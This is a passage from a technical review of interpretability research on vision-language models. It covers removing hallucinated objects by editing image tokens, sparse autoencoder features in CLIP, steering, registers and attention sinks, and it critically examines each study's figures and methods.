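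At those settings, the edit reverses the part of k along t as well as removing the original. It multiplies that part by 1 − α, which is −2.5 in LLaVA-1.5. For k = (3, 4) and t = (1, 0), α = 1 gives (0, 4), while α = 3.5 gives (−7.5, 4), so the edited token points away from the word more strongly than it originally pointed towards it. This resembles steering more than deletion. A success shows that the direction is useful for changing captions, but not that the model had been relying on the small part of k originally along t.

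Hallucinated objects were much easier to edit out than real ones. When Jiang and colleagues targeted one object at a time, 86.0% of the hallucinated objects disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's captions, but only 6.9% of the real ones did. In InstructBLIP the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. They conclude that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the image tokens. Hallucinated objects might also disappear more easily after any disturbance, since the model may have given them only slightly higher probability than other words. An edit of the same size along an unrelated direction would help distinguish these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one.

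Removing an object also doesn't stop the model from inventing another. Editing out all known hallucinations in a picture at once removed 72.8% of the targeted objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions, but the total number of hallucinations fell by only 23.3%. This implies that the edited captions contained roughly 50 new hallucinated objects for every 100 original ones.

In practice, a model's hallucinations are not known in advance, so for a more realistic test, Jiang and colleagues used internal confidence to choose which objects to edit out. They removed objects with c_o below 0.1 in LLaVA-1.5 and below 0.2 in InstructBLIP. The test used 500 MSCOCO images that they had not used to choose the settings. The table also includes OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model selects words. The paper appears to have swapped the headings of its two CHAIR scores, so the table lists them in the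 order that agrees with the paper's other results.

| Model and method | Hallucinated objects | Captions with a hallucination (CHAIR_s) | Mentions that are hallucinated (CHAIR_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, beam search | 583 | 52.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 462 | 44.8% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ProjectAway | 444 | 42.0% | 12.2% |
| InstructBLIP, beam search | 564 | 53.4% | 14.6% |
| InstructBLIP, OPERA | 472 | 45.6% | 13.9% |
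| InstructBLIP, ProjectAway | 419 | 43.8% | 12.5% |

ProjectAway reduced the number of hallucinated objects by 23.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and 25.7% in InstructBLIP compared with beam search, the word-selection method it builds on. Compared with OPERA, the reductions were 4% and 11%. Part of the improvement seems to come from captions that mention fewer objects. Dividing each count of hallucinated objects by the matching CHAIR_i score suggests that the edited captions mentioned about 6% fewer objects in LLaVA-1.5 and 13% fewer in InstructBLIP. But the share of mentions that were hallucinated also fell, so mentioning fewer objects can't explain the whole improvement.

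### A readable word may have no effect on the answer

Jiang and colleagues changed the hidden states and saw different captions. Krojer and colleagues' published results come only from reading hidden states, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the words LatentLens returns affect what a VLM writes. They tried setting some of the more and less interpretable tokens to zero, but some language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish.

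The proportion of readable image tokens is a poor guide to how well a model describes a picture. Among the VLMs tested, those built on DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, wrote the worst captions, yet their image tokens were as readable as the others. With LLaMA3, LatentLens read 77.4% of the tokens from DINOv2 and 62.3% of those from SigLIP, while the caption scores were 4.46 for DINOv2 and 6.95 for SigLIP.

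VLMs also give wrong answers when the right answer is readable. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They used LogitLens to rank the vocabulary for each image token inside the box around the object, and scored the right answer by the share of competing answers that ranked below it. If "red" ranks 40th, "blue" 25th, "green" 90th and "yellow" 300th, the score for red is 2/3. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers, so this method needs some training, unlike the three decoding methods. A similar classifier checked whether the object itself was readable.

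Both the object and its correct attribute were readable in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Since the classifiers make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on the true rates. They ran the classifiers on pictures in which they had made the relevant object harder to see, and used

$$\text{lower bound} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found, original picture})}{P(\text{no evidence found, weakened picture})}$$

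with both probabilities taken over the model's errors. The bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. LLaVA-1.6's numbers imply that the classifiers still found evidence in about 3 in 10 of the weakened pictures. The bounds are valid only if the classifiers are no more likely to report evidence when the model has truly encoded none.

As in Fu and colleagues' tests of image encoders, the researchers chose which patches the classifiers examined, an advantage the VLM did not have. Some of the VLM's errors may therefore come from failing to locate the object rather than failing to use its colour after locating it. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's region, they corrected errors twice as often in cases where the classifiers had found evidence as in cases where the classifiers had not. This suggests that the readings identify information the model can use, even though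 it answered wrongly without the increased attention.

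## Splitting representations into features with sparse autoencoders

LogitLens and similar methods match a whole vector with words, but the vector for one patch can contain information about an object, its colour and its background at once. The vector's individual coordinates, called neurons, are no easier to interpret, because one neuron may respond to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction that combines many coordinates.

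A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions. Researchers train it on a frozen model's vectors, without labels, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is called the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is called a feature. A feature's activation is the amount of its direction in a given vector.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

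The encoder turns a vector v into a list z of activations, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_k by its activation and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

Here b is a learned offset. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|v-\hat v\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$$

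The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activations. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller activations.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and the SAE has three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "grass" with (0, 1) and "car" with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and b is zero. For v = (3, 2), the dot products are 3, 2 and −3.4. ReLU sets the last one to zero, so the activations are 3, 2 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the vector as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), which represents a dog on grass. The vector (−1.2, −1.6) activates only "car", at 2. Three features can share two coordinates because only some of them are active at a time.

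Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for each layer of a CLIP image encoder, each turning 768 coordinates into 49,152 features.

A larger penalty λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. If the activations in the dog example could take any value, the loss at λ = 0.5 would be lowest with 2.75 for "dog" and 1.75 for "grass", which makes the reconstruction slightly too short. At λ = 4, the best values would be 1 and 0, so the grass would disappear from the reconstruction. Many SAEs avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more features than others.

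Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and clear features on CLIP. The SAE reproduced 31.3% of the variance in the embeddings with K = 1, 66.8% with K = 20, and 74.9% with K = 50, but lower values of K gave features with clearer meanings. The researchers chose K = 20 as a compromise, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

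### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Pach and colleagues also proposed a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature look alike. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the model and record the feature's activation on each.
2. Rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Measure the cosine similarity s between every pair of images with a separate encoder, DINOv2.
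4. Average these similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations, a_n and a_m.

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper describes this weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature active on 10 of 1,000 images could score at most about 0.0001. The paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the researchers probably divided by the sum of the weights.

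Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koala photographs and 0.1 on a picture of a truck. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the truck picture. The score is 0.75, compared with 0.37 for an unweighted average, because the truck picture's low activation gives it little weight.

In each of five layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57 when the SAE was no wider than the layer and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A neuron's values usually spread around an average, so after rescaling, most images have a middling activation and the score is close to the similarity of two arbitrary images. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images don't count toward its score. The best of tens of thousands of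 features could also reach 1.00 by responding to a few nearly identical photographs. Typical scores rose only until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, and in much wider SAEs they fell below those of the narrowest one.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment in a study with 71 participants. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids of images and chose the one whose images looked more alike. Each grid held the 16 images that most strongly activated one neuron or feature. The majority of the three answers to a question agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is a good guide to large differences in how similar the top images look. The study didn't test weaker activations, where a feature that seems to mean "koala" might also respond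 to something else.

### Steering a VLM through its image encoder

To test whether a feature affects what a VLM writes, Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into LLaVA-1.5-7B after layer 22 of its CLIP encoder. They set one feature's activation to a fixed value at every patch, decoded the result and passed it to the unmodified projector and language model. When they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" feature made the poem mention pencils, and at high values the poem was only about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to a negative value removed the knives but not the strawberries from a description of a cutting board.

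They also asked LLaVA for a one-word description while setting one feature at a time to 100, then measured the CLIP similarity between the answer and the feature's top 16 images. For comparison, ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.283 with their own class names and 0.185 with random ones.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
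| 1,000 ImageNet images, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The answers were about a quarter of the way from the random value to the correct value before steering, and more than three quarters of the way after it. This shows that many features can change the answer, but a one-word test can't show how steering affects the rest of a description.

Replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to learn. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to decode the activations before and after the change and add only the difference to the original vector. For a single feature this gives

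$$v' = v + (\alpha - z_k)\, d_k$$

The SAE's errors cancel out, leaving ordinary steering with a vector, except that the direction comes from its dictionary instead of a contrast between two sets of examples.

### Steerable features in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured how many features can control CLIP's own output. They raised one feature at all patches of an image and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before (P) and after (P̃) the change. A feature's steerability is the squared change in probability, summed over words w and averaged over images i:

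$$S = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2$$

A feature that moves all the probability onto one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, equivalent to an even spread over about ten words or fewer. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features were steerable, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable, similar to the share of the original neurons.

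The SAE's advantage comes from having many more features than there are neurons. When a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features were sampled, the neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words and the features to about 550. But the samples contained roughly 190 neurons and 12,000 features, so a single neuron was more likely than a single feature to add a word. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature has only one meaning, because a high-scoring feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally.

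Even at full strength, some other features changed the output little or not at all, while others spread the probability over many words, sometimes hundreds or thousands. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not matter to CLIP's output, that they may work only in combination with others, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word. The steerability test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a low score is only weak evidence that CLIP ignores a feature. Nor does a high score prove that CLIP normally relies on the feature, because the test uses an activation of 150 at every patch, which may never occur naturally.

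### Suppressing misleading features

Removing features is a better test of whether CLIP uses them. Joseph and colleagues chose two datasets in which CLIP tends to rely on an irrelevant clue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to identify gender, and the clue was hair colour. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the clue was the background.

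They selected features that were more active on average when the clue was present, such as features for blond hair, and set them to zero. They used validation images to decide how large this difference had to be. The table shows accuracy on the test images for the layers with the best results.

| Dataset and layer | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
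| CelebA, layer 7 | 92.78% | 93.61% | 77.78% | 81.11% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | 68.81% | 71.95% | 22.43% | 24.61% |

Setting original neurons to zero by the same procedure gave no improvement, so the SAE separated something that the neurons had mixed together. But the gains were small. All the CelebA worst-group scores are multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 pictures, and the improvement would then be six more correct answers. With a looser rule that allowed some loss of accuracy in the other groups, the worst-group scores rose to 86.67% on CelebA and to 36.6% on Waterbirds, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

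Joseph and colleagues conclude that suppression works best in the middle layers. This holds for CelebA, where layers 7 and 8 of the 12 (numbered from 0) tied for the best score. For Waterbirds, however, layer 2 was best, and seven layers gave no improvement in the worst group. The researchers suggest that CLIP processes diffuse features such as backgrounds earlier than local ones such as hair.

Their third test used images with misleading text, such as an ordinary photograph with the word "tiger" written on it, which can make CLIP answer "tiger". They set 495 features to zero, about 1% of the dictionary, and compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which adds one learned token before each class name. They tested only the last layer, so the results don't cover middle layers. The table gives accuracy on three collections of such images.

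| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On its own, this defence was slightly better than the learned token on one collection and worse on two. Combining it with the learned token was clearly better only on the third collection.

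### Features for images and features for text

A dictionary trained on both image and caption embeddings mostly learns features that are specific to one modality, rather than, for example, one "surfboard" feature for both. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 600,000 MSCOCO embeddings from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. They scored each feature by the share of its average activation that came from images. Most scores were near 0 or 1, and features used almost exclusively for one modality accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

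Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether features that respond only to images or only to text simply reflect the modality gap by marking an input as one or the other. They used each feature's direction to classify embeddings as images or captions, and many did little better than chance. They attribute the single-modality responses to the rule that keeps only the strongest activations. For example, suppose a surfboard direction scores 0.30 on photographs of surfboards and 0.25 on their captions, and only features above 0.28 are kept. The feature then responds only to images, although its direction barely distinguishes images from text.

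Matching images and captions can still be similar, because separate features can have similar directions. If the reconstructions of an image x and a caption y use activations z(x) and z(y), their dot product is

$$\hat x\cdot\hat y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a Bridge Score for each pair of image and text features. They multiply the two features' activations by the cosine between their directions, then average the result over matching image-text pairs. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0.4 with a cosine of 0.6 contribute 0.12. A visual "surfboards" feature had high scores with a cluster of related text features.

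Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that images and text represent the same concept in different directions. They trained separate SAEs on images and text and looked for features that were active on matching pairs. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. An SAE with enough features will reconstruct both directions more accurately by giving each its own feature. Some of this angle could come from training the SAEs separately, since two SAEs trained on the same embeddings also learn somewhat different directions.

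The explanations lead to different remedies. Lee and colleagues keep the two dictionaries separate and match their features afterwards, which they report improves reconstruction, retrieval and steering. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, see the split as partly a product of SAE training and add a penalty that favours shared features:

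$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_k \sqrt{z_k(x)^2+z_k(y)^2}$$

The penalty is 5 if an image and its caption activate the same feature at 3 and 4, but 7 if they activate two different features at those strengths. Kaushik and colleagues report more shared features and fewer unused ones. They also prove that any fully split dictionary for aligned embeddings can be turned into one with shared features, but their construction adds a feature for every image-caption pair, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size exists. Changing how the encoder selects features can also help. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found shared features with an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses features one after another.

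Inside a VLM, image features may be harder to separate than text features. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on the image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B together. At layer 15, the average monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. These scores may not be directly comparable, because unrelated texts can be more alike than unrelated images. In one picture, a feature for a park bench also responded to the grass. Encouraging neighbouring, related patches to share features raised the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching image region from 0.516 to 0.594.

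### Training sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built the features into the model during training. They trained CLIP with its usual kind of contrastive loss, but enlarged each embedding from 768 to 55,296 coordinates and applied ReLU to set negative values to zero. Each coordinate serves as a feature, and the method uses no decoder or reconstruction term.

These changes produce sparse embeddings because the cosine of two vectors without negative values is never below 0, and is 0 only when they have no active features in common. The model can therefore push mismatched pairs apart by giving them different features. A matching pair is similar only through features active in both, so training also favours features shared by images and text. Qin and colleagues found that most features were shared, even after only 1% of training. In smaller trials, ReLU gave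 better accuracy than an activation penalty or a TopK rule, possibly because it let sparsity develop gradually.

They trained two large sparse models, with different limits on the temperature, and a dense model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They also tested an SAE that Joseph's group had added to a smaller CLIP model after training. The table gives average accuracy on six general and six fine-grained classification benchmarks, and how often each model ranked the right image or caption first on MSCOCO.

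| Model | Active features | General | Fine-grained | Right image first | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, dense | 100% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Large, Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| Large, Sparse+ | 0.47% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 41.8% | 57.0% |
| Small, dense | 100% | 57.5% | 71.1% | | |
| Small, SAE reconstruction | 2.8% | 56.6% | 69.5% | | |

The large sparse models matched the dense one in classification, while adding an SAE to the small model lowered its score by about one or two points. But the sparse models were worse at retrieval, especially the sparser one. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while MSCOCO captions often mention several subjects. The larger output layer added 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers don't know whether this or sparsity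 explains the gains in classification.

Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to Llama 3.1 8B to make a VLM they could steer. Sparse+ features also respond to text, so typing "cat" into the text encoder identifies the features to change in the image, whereas Pach and colleagues had to inspect images to name their features. In a test on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Qin and colleagues set the true label's strongest features to zero and raised those of a random label, which moved the VLM's answers away from the true label and towards the random one. Raising many features strongly also produced abnormally long, broken answers, so they settled on changing one or two features at a moderate strength.

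Pach and colleagues measured steering with a different score and didn't report how often answers broke down, so we can't tell from the results which method steers better. Sparse CLIP also can't replace SAEs for studying existing models, because it trains a new model and explains only that one.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should contain it too. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features on the same SigLIP2 embeddings. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the features one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most used features of each SAE, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. The unstable features were mostly rare ones, including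 some with clear meanings such as "yaks". So anyone who wants to find or suppress a rare concept can't count on a second SAE containing the same feature.

Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image encoder, then separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, a pair passes when

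$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

A match barely passes if it changes the output in the same direction but by half as much. With dictionaries of 6,144 features, 12% of pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41% at layer 11 of both DINOv2 and SigLIP. Halving the dictionary at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share to 70%. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so chance does not explain the passing pairs. Replacing the match with a combination of up to eight features hardly helped, which is evidence that the second SAE had not merely split the feature into parts. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give more consistent results.

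### Simpler baselines

Even when SAE features are reproducible, using them may work no better than a simpler method. Qin and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which SAEs had no clear advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on SAE features were not consistently better than probes trained on the original vectors, and Farrell and colleagues (2024) got a similar result when they tried to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model.

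The main reply is that SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. They also perform well as dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed embeddings more accurately at the same sparsity than semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older way of splitting data into weighted sums.

This reply is weaker for tasks where the concept is known in advance. Joseph and colleagues needed pictures labelled by hair colour to choose which features to suppress. With the same labels, they could have computed the average vectors for pictures with and without blond hair, and removed the single direction given by their difference. They instead compared their method with removing neurons and removing random features, which are easier baselines for an SAE to beat.

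## What happens when image tokens are removed or attention is redirected

Setting a sparse autoencoder's feature to zero tests whether a model uses one direction in its vectors. Researchers can also remove whole image tokens, or adjust how much attention they receive, and check whether the model's answers change. Most of these experiments concern a few image tokens that receive far more attention than the others, even though these tokens usually represent blank background.

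### Long vectors in image encoders

Image encoders give a few patches much longer vectors than the rest. In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most patch vectors in a VLM's image encoder were shorter than 60, while about 1% had lengths between roughly 60 and 250. The long vectors came from patches that look like their neighbours, such as sky or a bare wall, and pointed in nearly the same direction.

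*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how researchers first dealt with these outliers. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that encoders seem to use uninformative patches as working space for information about the whole picture. They trained encoders with registers, which are extra tokens that represent no patch. The registers took over the outliers' role, and the patch vectors became smoother. DINOv3, a later encoder, also has trained registers and uses a second technique, Gram anchoring, to stabilise patch vectors.

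In 2025, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining. They traced the outliers to a small set of neurons in the encoder's feed-forward networks. Their method, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *OccamToken*, appends one extra token r. For each of these neurons k, it gives r the highest activation found in any patch i and then sets the neuron to zero in every patch:

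$$h_{r,k} \leftarrow \max_i h_{i,k}, \qquad h_{i,k} \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for all patches } i$$

The long vector then appears in the register instead of the patches. A linear probe on the register classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as one on the encoder's summary token, so the register contains information about the whole image.

Hong and colleagues investigated what kind of information registers hold. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they treated each vector's coordinates as a signal and measured how much of its energy was in slow variations. Registers from two encoders scored higher than the average patch vector and the summary token, which they interpret as a sign of smooth, scene-level information such as lighting and layout. This evidence is indirect because the score describes the vector and correlated only moderately with slow variation in the picture itself. Adding register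 information to a frozen image generator improved its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 20.5 to 20.1.

### Attention sinks in the language model

In language models, some tokens attract a lot of attention whatever the input. These attention sinks are often punctuation marks or the start token. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that some image tokens in VLMs behave the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the words "knife" and "cup" each attended to the relevant object, but both also attended to the same few unrelated image patches.

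Kang and colleagues identified these tokens by unusually large values in particular coordinates of the hidden state. The coordinates depend on the language model. In LLaMA-2 7B, from which LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model was developed, they are 1415 and 2533, which are also extreme in the start token. The test divides the larger of the two values by the root mean square of all D coordinates:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

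A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. With 4,096 coordinates, φ can't exceed 64, the value it would have if every other coordinate were zero. At φ = 20, one coordinate accounts for almost 10% of the vector's squared length, which is 400 times the average coordinate's share.

To test whether the model uses image sinks, Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to them. Performance barely changed, but it dropped clearly when they instead masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. Even with the sinks masked, information from them could still reach the text tokens through other image tokens.

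### Why attention received does not measure use

A token can receive most of the attention and still contribute little to the result. In each attention head, position i collects a weighted sum of value vectors v from the positions j that it can attend to:

$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Attention maps show only the weights α, but a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.40 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a patch showing a dog has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2. The sink looks eight times as important on the map, but it contributes a vector of length 0.04, while the dog patch contributes one of length 0.10.

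A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The head can put this weight on a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Kang and colleagues measured these contributions in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that image sinks added much less than other image tokens.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) extended this to ten recent VLMs in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They used V*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures, with a box marking the relevant object. They defined an image sink as a token outside that box that received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. Seven of the ten models had substantial sinks. In four of these, at the layer where sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only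 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

The length of a token's hidden state identified sinks in only some model families, as did the length of its value vector. The direction of the key, the vector that determines how much attention a token attracts, identified them in all seven. Zhang and colleagues compared each image token's key with that of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. After they subtracted the average image key from both, the cosine similarity between the two keys separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly.

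They then changed the keys to test whether this direction causes the attention. On 20 pictures, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys reduced their share of image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Eight random image tokens received 91% to 97% of the image attention when given the text sink's key, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

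For a milder edit to the whole model, Zhang and colleagues shifted only the part of each sink's key k that lies along the text sink's key direction u, a vector of length 1. They set it to m, the median for all image keys:

$$k' = k - (k \cdot u - m)\,u$$

If u = (1, 0), k = (5, 2) and m = 0.5, the new key is (0.5, 2). The token keeps its value vector and the rest of its key, but loses the large component along u that made it a sink. The table shows the effect on V*.

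| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Most-attended image token is on the target object | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 97% |

The freed attention went back to the text sink, and the target object received no more than before. The object became the highest point on the attention map only because the sinks were gone. Accuracy changed by at most three points, so these models did not rely on the image sinks, and the sinks did little harm.

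The three Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers use a sliding window, in which each position can attend only to a limited number of recent positions. When many image tokens separate the question from the text sink, the question can't attend to that sink in those layers, and image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers, and editing their keys changed the model's predictions much more than in the other families. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the pictures until the whole input fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text. So image sinks may matter in models with a different attention pattern, even though they don't in LLaVA or Qwen.

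Sinks do affect methods that use attention maps to choose image regions. Zhang and colleagues had models reason step by step and, at the first point of high uncertainty, inserted an enlarged crop of the most-attended region. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the crop missed the target 78% of the time when chosen from the raw map and 10% of the time when chosen from the cleaned map. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the raw map and 3.7 with the cleaned one, though the 3.7-point gain was not statistically significant. A crop that usually misses shouldn't help much, so part of the benefit may come from something other than seeing the target enlarged. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested with both maps, the average gain was 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

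### Moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image

If sinks use up attention without contributing, moving that attention to other image tokens might improve a model's answers. Kang and colleagues built a method for this called Visual Attention Redistribution. It applies the following steps to every text token, in all layers except the last:

1. Discard attention heads that put less than 20% of their attention on the image.
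2. Among the remaining heads, keep those in which non-sink tokens receive at least a share ρ of the image attention. The researchers set ρ to 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for hallucination tests and 0.9 for tests of visual detail.
3. In the heads that remain, take 60% of the attention away from all sinks.
4. Divide it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

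The table gives some of the results.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_s (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 45.0 → 43.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 20.6 → 17.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 32.4 → 31.8 |

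Every score in the table improved, though most gains were small, and the two newer models hardly changed on GQA. Accuracy rose most on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The method depended on choosing which heads to modify. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they checked.

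These results are weaker evidence about image sinks than they seem, because the method also takes attention from sinks in the text. Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention on the start token, 5% on an image sink, 25% on other image tokens and 20% on other text. The method moves 33% of the head's attention to the non-sink image tokens, raising their share from 25% to 58%. Of that 33%, 30 percentage points come from the start token and only 3 from the image sink.

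This is typical because of how the method selects heads. With ρ = 0.8, image sinks hold at most 20% of the image attention in any selected head, so moving 60% of their share could raise the attention on other image tokens by at most 15%. Any larger increase must come from text sinks. The improvement may therefore show that LLaVA benefits from more attention to the image in certain heads, whether or not image sinks exist.

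Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit in their models. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, the target object received up to 2.6 times as much attention, but accuracy stayed the same. This doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because Zhang and colleagues used newer models and didn't select heads the way Kang and colleagues did. It does suggest that a shortage of attention didn't cause these models' errors.

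### Encoder outliers and language-model sinks are different tokens

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B found that the encoder's long vectors and the language model's sinks are mostly separate. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed the three to five patches per picture whose encoder vectors were longer than 100. Inside the language model, these tokens had extreme values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, while the language model's own sinks had theirs in 1415 and 2533.

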